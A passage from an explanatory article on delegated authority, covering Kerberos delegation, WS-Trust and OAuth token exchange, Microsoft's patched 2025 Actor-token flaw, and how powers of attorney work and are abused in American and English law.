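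Most of these defences are free, yet many networks lack them. The agencies blame permissive defaults, support for old protocols, a lack of diagnostic tools, and hard-to-see relationships between accounts. Changing the defaults for new domains does not help the many decades-old ones.

In the interview *Why Active Directory weaknesses stay open for years* (Zorz, 2026), David Fuhr, who ran a security programme for municipal administrations, gives a more practical explanation. His programme expected 10 to 15 municipalities and got 27, which worked on their Windows servers together for 12 weeks. They already knew they had a problem, because a statewide audit had given many of them reports of up to 150 pages. But a municipality with one or two administrators has too much other work, and Fuhr thinks more money for tools would not change this. Changing some settings, such as LDAP signing, can break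 working systems, so the group tested changes in a lab and planned how to undo them. The municipalities volunteered, and the programme covered much more than delegation, but the same obstacles apply to fixing delegation.

### Still better than what it replaced

Constrained delegation has many faults, but the 2003 and 2012 schemes still leave an intruder with less than unconstrained delegation does. Suppose that someone takes over Maria's web server:

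| Scheme | Whom the intruder can impersonate | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Anyone who connects | Any service |
| Constrained, without protocol transition | Anyone who connects | Services that share an account with a listed target |
| Constrained, with protocol transition | Nearly any user | Services that share an account with a listed target |
| Resource-based | Nearly any user | Accounts that list the web server |

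Shamir's combination of the two schemes can turn the second row into the third. Now that Microsoft has fixed Bronze Bit, accounts that administrators have protected from delegation are exempt in every row.

Microsoft's *Credential theft made easy with Kerberos delegation* gives the example of Norma, who controls a web server that Adam visits. If the server has unconstrained delegation, she can open his mailbox without his knowledge. If delegation is limited to a list containing only a database server, she can still pose as Adam to that server but cannot open his mailbox. The list protects very little if the listed target is a domain controller.

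Some of the people who have broken constrained delegation still recommend it. In *You Win Some, You CheckSum* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the Silverfort researchers who found the 2025 flaw call constrained delegation one of the safest ways to let applications impersonate users. Crowe considers the resource-based scheme the most secure of the three, and the six agencies advise organisations to use it wherever a computer needs delegation. The scheme limits delegation to a short list of permitted accounts for each target. Shamir's advice to block it where nobody uses it is compatible with this, because an organisation that doesn't need delegation gets only the risk that somebody will edit the attribute.

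## What did ActAs and OnBehalfOf add in web services, and what replaced them?

Kerberos works best inside one organisation. In the 2000s, companies wanted their programs to call one another over the web, often across organisations with different login systems. WS-Trust, a standard from the industry consortium OASIS, lets a program ask a server to exchange one kind of token for another that the next service accepts. OnBehalfOf and ActAs are optional fields in that request, used when the program acts for someone else.

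### Assertions and token services

OASIS's *WS-Trust 1.4* (2012) defines a claim as a statement about a person, program or other resource, such as a name, group or privilege, and a security token as a collection of claims. A security token service (STS) is a web service that checks the evidence a program sends it and issues a new token for services that trust the STS. The KDC does a similar job in Kerberos, but an STS can handle many formats, including Kerberos tickets and X.509 certificates.

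The token was often an assertion in SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), another OASIS standard. An assertion is a statement about a subject, such as Maria, and is normally signed by its issuer. It is written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with a tag. It can contain conditions on its use, such as when it becomes valid and when it expires. A sample assertion in the blog post *ActAs in WS-Trust 1.4* is valid for one hour.

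By default, a requester gets a token tied to a secret key, which it uses for proof of possession, but it can ask for a bearer token instead. OASIS explicitly left revocation out of WS-Trust. A requester can ask the STS to cancel a token, and the STS must then refuse to validate or renew it, but a service that checks tokens offline would not detect the cancellation.

### One request through three services

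Suppose that Maria opens her company's expenses page, a web front end. The page needs a summary from a report service, which needs figures from a payroll service. Both back-end services accept assertions from the company's STS. With ActAs, the request might go like this:

1. Maria logs in at the STS, which gives her browser an assertion about her. The browser passes it to the expenses page.
2. The page asks the STS for a token that will work at the report service. It identifies itself with its own credential and puts Maria's assertion in the ActAs field.
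3. The STS checks both credentials and its own rules on who may act for whom. It signs a new assertion about Maria that also identifies the page, and encrypts the matching secret key so that only the page can read it.
4. The page sends the new assertion to the report service and proves that it has the key.
5. The report service puts that assertion in the ActAs field of its own request and gets a token for the payroll service.
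6. The payroll service checks the token and returns the figures.

Each hop requires a request to the STS, and Maria plays no part after step 1. WS-Trust defines the message format but not the rules the STS applies in step 3, so each organisation has to write its own.

### OnBehalfOf and ActAs

OASIS's *WS-Trust 1.3* had an OnBehalfOf field but no ActAs. In March 2008 Marc Goodner of Microsoft, one of the standard's editors, pointed out a gap. As Goodner, in *Missing element for requesting a security token to actas a different identity*, explained, a service had no way to ask for a token for its own use that would let it act as somebody else. He described three situations:

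| Field | Who asks the STS | Who uses the token |
|---|---|---|
| OnBehalfOf | A gateway that passes on Maria's request | Maria |
| DelegateTo | Maria's software | The expenses page |
| ActAs | The expenses page | The expenses page |

DelegateTo has the same drawback as a proxiable Kerberos ticket, because Maria's software has to know in advance which service the page will call. One message can contain both OnBehalfOf and ActAs. For example, if the page sent its request through a gateway, the gateway would name the page in OnBehalfOf and Maria in ActAs.

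OASIS added ActAs in version 1.4, with Goodner's wording. The requester expects the new token to contain information about the person in the ActAs field, and intends to use it "to act as this identity". The definition does not require the token to identify the requester as well. The definition of OnBehalfOf is the same in both versions and covers only the request, not what the new token should contain.

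The two fields also differ in the evidence they require. ActAs must contain a token for Maria or a reference to one, but OnBehalfOf can contain just a network address. The requester can optionally add a signature made with the other party's key. An STS that accepted an address without further evidence would be relying on the requester's claim, much as the KDC does in protocol transition.

Microsoft gave the fields a clearer meaning in Windows Identity Foundation (WIF), its toolkit for developers. Its documentation, which John Bradley quoted on the OAuth working group's mailing list in 2015, distinguishes them by the contents of the token:

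- An ActAs token contains claims about both the requester and the user.
- An OnBehalfOf token contains claims only about the user.

On this reading, ActAs is for delegation and OnBehalfOf is for impersonation, so with OnBehalfOf the payroll service would see only Maria. *Identity Delegation and Impersonation*, Micro Focus' manual for the login product Access Manager, recommends OnBehalfOf when only the original client's identity matters, and ActAs for passing identities through systems with several tiers.

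### A list that the relying party has to check

An ActAs token is useful only if the relying party pays attention to the intermediaries. SAML already had ways to record them, but they were advisory, so software that did not support delegation would probably ignore them and treat the request as Maria's own. OASIS's *SAML V2.0 Condition for Delegation Restriction Version 1.0* (2009) therefore puts the record among the conditions of the assertion, which a relying party has to process. In simplified form, the payroll service would receive:

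```
issuer       company's STS
subject      maria
audience     payroll service
valid        14:03 to 15:03
delegates    1. expenses page     14:02
             2. report service    14:03
```

The list runs from the oldest intermediary to the newest, and the times are optional. The payroll service has to evaluate the whole list, and should refuse the assertion unless it is willing to let every service on it act for Maria. If somebody breaks into the expenses page, this list, which proxy certificates lack, lets the payroll service refuse any request that passed through that page, even though the report service is making the request.

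Services that have not been updated may reject delegated assertions. OASIS considered delegation important enough to justify this disruption. Microsoft made the opposite choice in Kerberos, where a database that ignores the record of services still accepts the ticket.

Shibboleth, login software that many universities use, supports the condition. According to Shibboleth's *Delegation Rule*, an administrator can permit delegation in general or require particular delegates.

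### Who implemented them

WIF, Access Manager and Apache CXF, an open-source toolkit for web services, also supported WS-Trust's fields. Qlik's *WS-Trust 1.4 Support* describes CXF's version as a way for an intermediate service to pass the origin of a request to the final service. The Danish Agency for Digital Government published a WS-Trust profile that requires ActAs whenever a service requests a token for a user. It is unclear how many organisations used either field.

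Products that supported the same fields did not necessarily produce equivalent tokens. WS-Trust does not fix a token format. The SAML condition applies only to SAML 2.0, but Microsoft's *Windows Identity Foundation (WIF)* describes a sample project that issued SAML 1.1 tokens and a WIF property in which actors could be nested. Support for the standard also varied. WIF generally supported WS-Trust 1.3 and an earlier version, and took ActAs from 1.4. Under WS-Trust, a server should generally ignore an extension it does not recognise, so an older STS might have ignored ActAs and issued an ordinary token for the front end. OASIS intended WS-Trust to work across organisations, but Access Manager required clients and services to be in the same domain, according to Micro Focus' *WS-Trust Security Token Service*.

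The most visible problem was that experts disagreed about what the fields meant. In 2015 the OAuth working group was adapting them for its own tokens, and Bradley thought its draft had reversed them. Michael Jones of Microsoft replied that the explanations came directly from WS-Trust 1.4. Anthony Nadalin, also of Microsoft and an editor of WS-Trust, then contradicted Microsoft's documentation by comparing ActAs to protocol transition, which he labelled impersonation, and OnBehalfOf to constrained delegation. In the same thread, Brian Campbell, who had written a competing draft, said he did not consider WS-Trust a model of clarity.

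Bradley suspected that many developers had copied WIF. He proposed new terms, and the group eventually changed the old ones. According to a summary that Vladimir, of the software company Connect2id, quoted on the mailing list, draft 03 renamed "on_behalf_of" to "subject_token" and "act_as" to "actor_token". The similar names could confuse anyone moving from WS-Trust, because ActAs holds Maria's token, whereas the actor token represents the service.

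### Why OAuth took over

The best-documented reason for replacing WS-Trust is its format. In their standard for token exchange, Jones and colleagues explain that WS-Trust uses XML and SOAP, an XML format for messages between programs, while web developers had moved to ordinary web requests and JSON, a simpler text format. OAuth had also become popular. Token exchange requires only common tools for sending web requests and reading JSON.

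This explains why the designers wanted a replacement, but not why organisations stopped using WS-Trust. Confusion over ActAs and OnBehalfOf may also have discouraged people, though the mailing-list complaints come from those who were designing the alternative. Developers who wanted a working system could follow Microsoft's interpretation, and many seem to have done so.

Some services from the WS-Trust era still need SAML. Microsoft's current login platform can issue a SAML assertion in exchange for an OAuth token, so newer applications can call these older services.

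### Token exchange: subject and actor

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange became a standard, RFC 8693, in 2020. The server that issues the tokens, which OAuth calls the authorization server, acts as an STS. Suppose that the expenses page has received a token from Maria's browser and wants to call the report service. Its request can contain:

- a subject token, which represents Maria
- an actor token, which represents the page
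- an audience, naming the service where the page will use the new token
- a scope, listing what the page wants to do there

A request must include a subject token, but an actor token is optional. In an example by Jones and colleagues, the request has no actor token, so delegation is impossible and the new token identifies only the user. Even when a request includes an actor token, the server decides whether the new token names the actor.

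When the server does record delegation, it can put the actor in a field called "act". At the next hop, it puts the old field inside a new one. The payroll service would then receive something like:

```
issuer      company's authorization server
subject     maria
audience    payroll service
scope       expenses.read
expires     14:04
act         report service
   act      expenses page
```

The outer "act" is the current actor, and the inner one is the service that acted before it, the reverse of the SAML list's order. The larger difference is that the payroll service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are just history, as in the example of Maria's file store.

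If someone broke into the expenses page, the payroll service could use the SAML condition to reject every chain that includes the page. Under token exchange it couldn't do this, and its administrator would have to ask whoever runs the authorization server to stop issuing tokens to the page.

Jones and colleagues explain the rule only briefly, by treating the current actor as including the whole history of delegation. One argument for it is that the authorization server took part in each exchange and could have refused any of them, while the payroll service may have no information about services two hops away. But the rule makes the authorization server solely responsible for judging earlier hops, and the standard doesn't specify that server's policy.

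The server can use a field called "may_act" to help decide whether to allow a hop. If the field in Maria's token names the expenses page, the page may become her actor, and the server can refuse another service that presents the same token. The field is optional. To authorise the report service in the same way, the server would have to name that service in the token it issues to the page.

Other protections are also optional. The server can accept requests from services that do not identify themselves, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who stole a token could then trade it for others. They suggest using the scope to limit abuse, but do not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Attenuation therefore depends on the server, whereas in SPKI it follows from the rule for combining certificates. A single request can also ask for more than a developer expects. For example,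 a request for the scopes "read" and "delete" at the report service and the payroll service asks for permission to read and delete at both services.

CERN's transfer service uses token exchange. Later drafts are meant to make the "act" field more uniform, because *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to use it across token types.

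### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

Microsoft's cloud login service, Entra ID, has its own on-behalf-of flow, built on an older OAuth request type with some Microsoft additions. It does not use WS-Trust's OnBehalfOf field or RFC 8693. According to Tyk, which makes API management software, Entra ID rejects requests in the RFC 8693 format.

Microsoft describes a similar basic sequence. The expenses page receives a token that names the page as its audience. It sends this token to Entra ID, proves its own identity and asks for a token for the report service. Entra ID checks both and issues the new token, which the page uses to call the report service.

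Microsoft decides some points that RFC 8693 leaves open. A service can exchange only a token that names it as the audience. The flow works only for people, not for programs that act in their own name. The new token carries permissions that someone has consented to delegate, not the roles an administrator has given the application itself. This is meant to keep users from using the application to reach things they should not see.

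The report service cannot show Maria a consent screen because she is not using it directly, so the company has to get her consent (or an administrator's) earlier. Entra ID can combine the permissions for both applications on one screen. If the next service requires a fresh check, such as a code from her phone, Entra ID refuses the exchange and returns an error. The report service passes the error back to the application Maria is using, which asks her for the code.

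Microsoft's On-Behalf-Of flow issues only bearer tokens. In Microsoft's sample, the new token identifies the user and the application that requested the token, but has no field for the application the user started from. The flow therefore shows only one step of delegation, while the "act" field can record the whole chain.

### The actor-token flaw of 2025

Microsoft's own services also used an older and much weaker method. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema describes finding it while preparing conference talks on Exchange, Microsoft's email system. He calls it the most serious flaw in Entra ID that he will probably ever find.

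Entra ID keeps each organisation's users, groups and settings in a separate tenant. When Exchange needed another Microsoft service to do something for a user, it obtained an undocumented "Actor token" from Microsoft. (This is unrelated to the actor token in RFC 8693.) Exchange then put the Actor token inside a second token that named the user. Entra ID had signed the Actor token, but the outer token was unsigned, so Exchange could use one Actor token to act as any user in the tenant at the chosen service for 24 hours.

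Under token exchange, the authorization server signs the user's name and the actor's together. With Actor tokens, the service simply asserted whom it was acting for, much like a Kerberos service that uses protocol transition. Mollema lists other missing protections:

- Nobody could revoke an Actor token during its 24 hours.
- Entra ID did not log the issue of Actor tokens.
- The tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the rules with which organisations restrict logins.

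These weaknesses should have been confined to one tenant, but an old interface to the directory, the Azure AD Graph API, did not properly check which tenant the Actor token came from. Mollema changed the tenant named in the outer token, expecting to be denied access, but the interface accepted the request. A token from his own test tenant let him act as any user in another tenant, including a Global Admin, who controls everything in it. He tested this only in tenants he had permission to use.

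An attacker could probably have taken over any tenant in the world and then reached its email, documents and cloud servers. The possible exceptions are tenants in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which Mollema could not test. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have gathered within minutes what they needed to compromise most tenants. No setting would have protected a customer. Reading the directory left no trace in the victim's logs. Changing something usually left an entry, but it would have looked like a real administrator's work to anyone who did not know what to look for. These entries combined the administrator's user name with the display name of Exchange, and Mollema and other researchers used this oddity to write a search for abuse.

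Microsoft responded quickly once it knew:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 July | Mollema reported the flaw |
| 17 July | Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide |
| 6 August | Microsoft blocked applications from using their own credentials to get Actor tokens for the old interface |
| 4 September | Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 |
| 17 September | Mollema published his account |

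MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they did not need to do anything, which was correct because the flaw was in Microsoft's own service. SecurityWeek (2025) objected that this disguised a far greater threat. Microsoft told Mollema that its internal records showed no abuse. Customers cannot confirm this because the old interface kept no record of what anyone read.

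The August change essentially limits these tokens to Microsoft's internal services. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 about removing such old methods from its systems, but Mollema notes that it has not disclosed how many services still use them. He thinks the missing check was a bad oversight, but that the design of Actor tokens is what made its possible consequences so large and hard to detect.

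## What authority does a power of attorney pass, and can it be passed on?

A power of attorney is a document, much older than digital tokens, in which one person (the principal) gives another (the attorney) authority over some or all of their affairs. Suppose Ruth, who is 78, signs one for her son Daniel. Daniel doesn't need to be a lawyer. Newer American statutes call him her "agent" because the older term, "attorney in fact", made people think of lawyers.

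Computer systems mostly protect the principal by limiting what a credential allows and how long it lasts, but Ruth's power of attorney may let Daniel do almost anything with her money for the rest of her life. The law compensates partly by restricting how he can pass the authority on, and partly by giving him duties that apply even if the document doesn't mention them.

In England and Wales, these rules come mainly from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which created the lasting power of attorney. In the United States they are state law. One model for them is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) from NCCUSL, a body of lawyers appointed by state governments to draft laws that every state can adopt. The model has legal force only where a legislature enacts it, as with the Colorado General Assembly's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2009). The lasting power has one version for health and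 welfare and another for property and money, and the property version is closer to the American model.

### General, limited and durable powers

A limited power might let Daniel sign the papers for the sale of one house and do nothing else. A general power covers most of Ruth's affairs. The Uniform Act includes an optional form with 13 subjects, such as real property, banking and taxes, and Ruth initials the ones she wants to grant. The Act defines each subject at length, so a bank can look up what Daniel may do. Proxy certificates never had a shared vocabulary like this for describing authority.

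A durable power survives the principal's loss of mental capacity. In England, according to the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, every power of attorney used to end automatically when the principal could no longer make their own decisions, which is often when it is most needed. Parliament changed this in 1985. American law changed too, and the Uniform Act makes every power durable unless the power expressly provides otherwise. NCCUSL assumed that most people would prefer this to having a court appoint a guardian.

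Ruth's durable power of attorney continues after she loses capacity, but she can revoke it only while she has capacity. After that, she can no longer cancel it or follow what Daniel does with it. It may also have no expiry date, since under the Uniform Act a power does not lapse with time unless its terms say when it ends.

Ruth can instead write that the power starts only when she loses capacity. In a survey that NCCUSL cites, 23 per cent of lawyers said their clients preferred this, against 61 per cent for immediate effect. It is hard for a bank to check whether this condition has been met. The Office of the Public Guardian's guide for banks and utility companies, *Supporting customers who may not be able to make their own decisions* (2025), gives the example of Roger, whose wife shows his bank a letter from a doctor stating that he could not decide about an operation. The bank refuses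 to let her take over his accounts, because someone who cannot make a medical decision may still be able to manage money.

### Can Daniel pass the authority on?

Under the Uniform Act, Daniel can delegate his authority only if the document expressly allows it. A general power to do everything Ruth could do is not enough. The same rule applies to making gifts, changing who receives her life insurance, and changing a trust. On the optional form, Ruth must initial each of these powers separately, below a warning.

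NCCUSL's reason for this list is that such acts could use up the principal's property or change who inherits it. That explains why gifts are on the list better than it explains why delegation is. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give a clearer reason for a related English rule, which is that the principal is giving authority to an attorney she has chosen. Ruth trusts Daniel because she knows him, and she may never have met the person he would pick. In SPKI's terms, a power of attorney's delegation flag is false unless the principal sets it to true.

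Suppose she does, and Daniel lets his cousin Nora act while he is abroad for three months. Under the Uniform Act, Nora is also an attorney, so she owes duties directly to Ruth. Daniel is not liable for Nora's mistakes if he chose and monitored her carefully. Nora would presumably also need express authority to pass the power to anyone else.

English law is stricter about replacing the attorney. A lasting power cannot let Daniel appoint a substitute or successor, even if Ruth wants it to. He may take advice, but according to the *Code of Practice* he generally cannot let someone else make a decision that she appointed him to make, unless she has authorised this in the power of attorney. He can also delegate to a limited extent in emergencies, and for tasks that she would not have expected him to do personally.

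Hiring help can be hard to distinguish from delegating. If Daniel gives Ruth's savings to a fund manager who buys and sells without asking him, the manager is making the investment decisions. Under the Uniform Act, a general grant of authority includes the right to hire such a manager, which settles the question. In England the question caused years of trouble, which Sheree Green describes in an article for the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body.

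In 2015 the Office of the Public Guardian, which registers lasting powers, advised that principals had to authorise this kind of management explicitly, and published a standard clause for doing so. Some fund managers then refused any attorney whose document lacked the clause. Principals who still had capacity could revoke the old power and pay for a new one. If the principal had lost capacity, the family had to apply to the Court of Protection or use simpler investments. Lawyers planned a test case, but the person it concerned died before the hearing. The Office later took legal advice, withdrew the guidance and suggested that principals consult a lawyer. Green still recommends a similar clause, because the guidance never bound the banks and at least one had refused attorneys without one before 2015. As with restricted proxy certificates, a grant is of little use if the relying party will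 not act on it.

Some powers that serve the person holding them can be passed on more easily. For example, a borrower may give a lender a power of attorney over property as security for a loan. Under the *Powers of Attorney Act 1971*, this power can pass to whoever takes over the lender's interest. The borrower is not relying on the lender's personal judgment, so the reason for the usual rule does not apply.

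### Successors and joint attorneys

Ruth can name several people without creating a chain. If she names Daniel and his sister Leah, each gets authority directly from Ruth, much as if she had signed two certificates. If they have to act together, the arrangement resembles an SPKI group in which both keyholders must agree. If she names Leah only as a replacement, Leah has no authority until Daniel stops acting, and she then takes his place rather than acting under him.

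| If the document contains no instruction | Uniform Act | Lasting power |
|---|---|---|
| Can Daniel delegate his decisions? | No | Generally not |
| Can Daniel choose his own successor? | No, but Ruth can allow it | No, and Ruth cannot allow it |
| How do Daniel and Leah act if Ruth names both? | Each can act alone | They must act together |

Both defaults in the last row have drawbacks. Two attorneys who can each act alone may make inconsistent decisions, and NCCUSL warns that they may compete for control of a principal who has lost capacity. Requiring them to agree slows decisions. Under a lasting power, if Daniel and Leah must act jointly and one of them dies, the power also ends unless Ruth has named a replacement or given other instructions. NCCUSL therefore suggests naming one attorney and one or more successors.

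### How a bank checks the document

Under the Uniform Act, a bank can usually verify a power of attorney offline, from the papers alone. If Ruth acknowledges her signature before a notary, an official who confirms that she signed, the law presumes that the signature is genuine. The bank can also ask Daniel to certify, under penalty of perjury, that Ruth is alive and has not revoked the power. His certification is weak evidence, because it comes from the person whose authority is in doubt, but a false statement would be a crime. A photocopy of the power generally has the same effect as the original.

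A bank that accepts an acknowledged power in good faith, without knowing of a problem, may treat it as valid even if somebody forged both Ruth's signature and the notary's, or if Daniel goes beyond what the document allows. The loss falls on Ruth, who can try to recover it from whoever caused it. Rivest's argument about revocation in SPKI instead assumed that the party accepting a certificate bears the risk.

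NCCUSL chose this rule because banks often turned attorneys away. In its survey, 63 per cent of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting a power accepted, and 17 per cent frequent difficulty. The Act therefore also penalises refusal. A bank has seven business days to accept an acknowledged power or ask for a certification, a translation or a lawyer's opinion, and five more to accept once it receives what it asked for. It cannot insist on its own form. If it refuses without a valid reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs. States can choose to limit the penalty to powers on the Act's standard form or a military one. A bank may still refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid, or if it reports suspected abuse of the principal to the authorities.

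The English system has a central register. A lasting power gives Daniel no authority until the Office of the Public Guardian registers it, which can take up to ten weeks. For powers registered since 2016, he can then give the bank a 13-character access code. The bank enters the code and Ruth's surname on a government website and sees who may act, how they must decide, and whether the power is still valid. The site also records the bank's name, so Ruth and any other attorneys can see who has checked.

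A paper copy can be out of date, for example if Ruth has removed an attorney since registration. For a similar reason, the Office tells banks not to accept a screenshot or printout of the online summary. Banks may still accept the original paper or a certified copy, and the Office also offers a free search of the register. A bank that checks the online summary once and files it could miss a later cancellation, and the Office only suggests that banks can ask to see the power again.

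English law also protects people who honestly rely on a power of attorney. If Daniel sells Ruth's house under a registered power that turns out to be invalid, the sale is still valid in the buyer's favour unless the buyer knew of the problem. Anyone who later buys the house from that buyer can rely on the sale without question if Daniel completed it within 12 months of the power's registration.

### Duties that the document does not mention

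A certificate or token specifies what its holder may do, but not which of the permitted actions to choose. A power of attorney does guide that choice, because Daniel is a fiduciary, meaning that the law obliges him to use his position of trust for someone else's benefit.

Three of his duties under the Uniform Act apply whatever the document contains. He must stay within his authority, act in good faith, and do what he knows Ruth reasonably expects, or act in her best interest if he does not know what she expects. Other duties apply unless Ruth changes them. He must be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his judgment, take proper care, and keep a record of every receipt and payment. He must also try to preserve her plans for who inherits, if he knows them and they are still in her interest.

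Daniel may benefit incidentally without breaching his duty of loyalty if he acts carefully and in Ruth's best interest. The Act allows this because most attorneys are relatives who expect to inherit or who own property jointly with the principal.

An attorney under a lasting power must also act in the principal's best interests, keep accounts, and normally keep the principal's money apart from his own. Acting in the principal's best interests includes considering the principal's values, so this duty can guide choices that a list of permitted actions would not. In an example from the *Code of Practice*, Mr Young, a long-standing member of the Green Party, appoints his solicitor without instructions about investments. The solicitor considers Mr Young's beliefs and buys shares only in socially and environmentally responsible companies.

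Daniel's duties are enforced mostly after he has acted. A bank does not have to ask whether he is being loyal to Ruth when he makes a payment, and he has to show his records only if Ruth, a court or one of a few other parties requests them. If he breaches his duties, he owes Ruth enough to restore her property to the value it would otherwise have had. Ruth may not be able to sue, so the Act also lets her relatives, her carer and public agencies, among others, ask a court to review his conduct.

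Daniel's role should at least be visible. Under the Uniform Act's form, he should sign with Ruth's name, followed by "by", his own signature and "as Agent". He is therefore acting as her delegate rather than impersonating her, although his valid acts bind Ruth as if she had done them herself.

### When the authority ends

Both kinds of power end when Ruth dies, or when she revokes them while she has capacity. They also end if Daniel dies, loses capacity or resigns, and nobody else can act. Several other events have different effects:

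| Event | Uniform Act | Lasting power |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney is the principal's spouse and they divorce | Authority ends when either files for divorce | Appointment ends when the marriage does |
| The principal goes bankrupt | Not on the list of events that end a power | Power over property and money ends |
| The principal signs a new power | Old power continues unless the new one revokes it | The same person can hold or share authority under more than one document |

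In either system, Ruth can state in the power of attorney that a divorce will not end a spouse's authority. If an American court appoints a guardian for her finances, Daniel normally keeps his authority until the court limits or ends it, but he also answers to the guardian.

The end of a power of attorney affects people only once they learn of it. Suppose Ruth dies on Monday. Daniel, who is travelling, sells her car on Tuesday and hears the news on Wednesday. Under the Uniform Act the sale binds her heirs, because Daniel and the buyer both acted in good faith without knowing of her death. In England, the *Powers of Attorney Act 1971* protects Daniel and the buyer in much the same way. SPKI's designers tried to remove this kind of uncertainty from revocation, whereas these legal rules leave it in place and determine who bears the loss.

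Under the Uniform Act, a bank is treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows. Suppose that Daniel learns of Ruth's death but still withdraws $5,000 from her account, at a branch whose staff have not heard. The bank is protected even if Leah has already told another branch, and Ruth's heirs would have to recover the money from Daniel.

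## How are powers of attorney abused, and do the safeguards work?

An attorney can abuse a power of attorney without forging or stealing it. Suppose Daniel moves $50,000 from Ruth's savings account to his own. Ruth signed the power of attorney, it covers banking, and the bank checks it correctly. The transfer is wrong only if Daniel is enriching himself, and the paperwork doesn't show whether he is, because he could be recovering care home fees that he paid for her. Protections against thieves, such as proof of possession, don't help here because Ruth gave Daniel the authority herself.

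### The Ferrara case

The New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Ferrara* (2006) describes such a case. George Ferrara was a retired stockbroker in Florida with no wife or children. In June 1999 he made a will that left everything to the Salvation Army. That December he went into hospital, and his nephew Dominick came to help. On 15 January 2000 they flew to New York, where Ferrara, malnourished and seriously ill, entered an assisted living home.

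Ten days later he signed New York's standard form, which made Dominick and Dominick's father, John, his attorneys and let either of them act alone. The printed text allowed gifts of up to $10,000 a year each to a spouse, descendants and parents, so it did not cover a nephew. But Ferrara also initialled a typed line that allowed gifts of any size to John and Dominick. A lawyer Dominick had consulted supplied the document. The notary, an acquaintance of Dominick's, gave Ferrara no legal advice and could not recall anyone using the word "gift".

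Ferrara died on 12 February, 18 days after signing. By then Dominick had transferred about $820,000 to himself, including IBM shares and about $300,000 in cash. He testified that his uncle had told him to do as he pleased with the money. The only other person who had heard this was Dominick's wife.

The Salvation Army learned of the will by luck, after a Florida doctor contacted Ferrara's executor about an unpaid bill. In 2004 a judge dismissed the charity's claim, finding that Ferrara had been competent to sign and that the charity had to prove the gifts invalid because the form expressly allowed them. An appeal court agreed. In June 2006, more than six years after the transfers, the state's highest court reversed the decision and sent the case back. It held that the typed line did not release Dominick from his duty to use the gift power in his uncle's best interest, which under the statute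 meant carrying out Ferrara's financial, estate or tax plans. The gifts did not meet that standard because they nearly impoverished Ferrara and contradicted his recent will.

The highest court reached this result without finding any fault in the document. New York judges still cite the ruling, for example in *Matter of Rosenthal*.

### How common is abuse?

Evidence on the abuse of powers of attorney is poor. Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts for *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse*, a 2013 study for the National Center for State Courts, an American research body. They found no reliable information on how often abuse happened or how much it cost. Most criminal justice agencies did not separate financial crimes against older people from those against other adults, or misuse of a power of attorney from other offences such as credit card fraud.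 The study cites an estimate that older people in Utah lost between $68 million and $300 million a year to all forms of financial exploitation, depending on how many cases went unreported.

Some later studies explore why abuse happens more than how often. Vincenti and Chapman (2019), in *Understanding Risk and Protective Factors for Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, interviewed 48 people from families in which someone held a power of attorney. Eighteen alleged exploitation by a relative, 27 did not, and three didn't know. The sample is far too small to give a national rate.

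Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues (2023), in *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, interviewed 31 relatives from 24 families, all of which had experienced such exploitation. The researchers looked for themes in the interviews and found three risk factors involving professionals:

- conflicts of interest between lawyers and attorneys
- lawyers who seemed to the relatives to lack competence
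- a lack of transparency about the arrangement

All three are plausible, and the first resembles Ferrara's case, in which the nephew found the lawyer. But the study included no families without abuse, so it can't show how much each factor raises the risk.

Official counts probably miss many cases. *Family Dynamics and Elder Financial Exploitation by Family-Member Powers-of-Attorney Agents* (Vincenti and Steinman, 2020) says that family privacy and dependence on the relative who holds the power of attorney lead to underreporting and few prosecutions.

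England and Wales have better counts because one office registers lasting powers and receives complaints about them. These figures come from the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026):

| Year to 31 March | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 11,266 | 13,183 |
| Concerns accepted for investigation | 3,823 | 3,645 |
| Investigations closed | 2,959 | 2,982 |
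| Share of closed investigations that led to court action | 11% | 13% |
| Average length of an investigation, in working days | 138 | 198 |
| Court applications about attorneys and deputies | 509 | 431 |

(A deputy is someone whom the Court of Protection appoints to manage the affairs of a person who has lost capacity, much like an American guardian. The concerns also cover deputies.)

The register held 10,620,245 powers at the end of March 2026, so there was about one concern for every 800. Sarah Sackman, the justice minister, used the previous year's figures to argue that abuse was "relatively rare", in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lasting Power of Attorney Debate* (2025). The ratio could overstate abuse because many concerns prove unfounded. But it could also understate abuse, because the register includes powers that nobody has begun to use and a principal who has lost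 capacity usually can't complain.

The outcomes are hard to interpret too. In 2025–26 the Office referred 72 per cent of concerns to other services. Its remit is narrow, and the Office of the Public Guardian's *Investigations at OPG* (2026) says that only about a third of the previous year's concerns fell within its legal powers. It investigates on behalf of people who lack capacity, and its oversight ends when the principal dies, so it could not have investigated Dominick Ferrara, whose uncle had died before the Salvation Army found out. Of the investigations it closed, 82 per cent needed no further action, but that includes both cases with no evidence of wrongdoing and cases that the investigation itself put right.

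Even basic figures have been unreliable. Sackman told MPs that 24 per cent of completed investigations had led to court action, but the Office later corrected this to 11 per cent after finding that it had counted old cases as newly closed.

Reports of abuse are rising. Citing a freedom of information request, Professional Adviser's *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (2026) reports a record of almost 12,000 complaints of financial misconduct by attorneys under lasting powers. The Office attributes the rise in concerns to the growing number of powers and greater public awareness. Neither count shows whether the typical attorney has become less honest.

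### Safeguards when the principal signs

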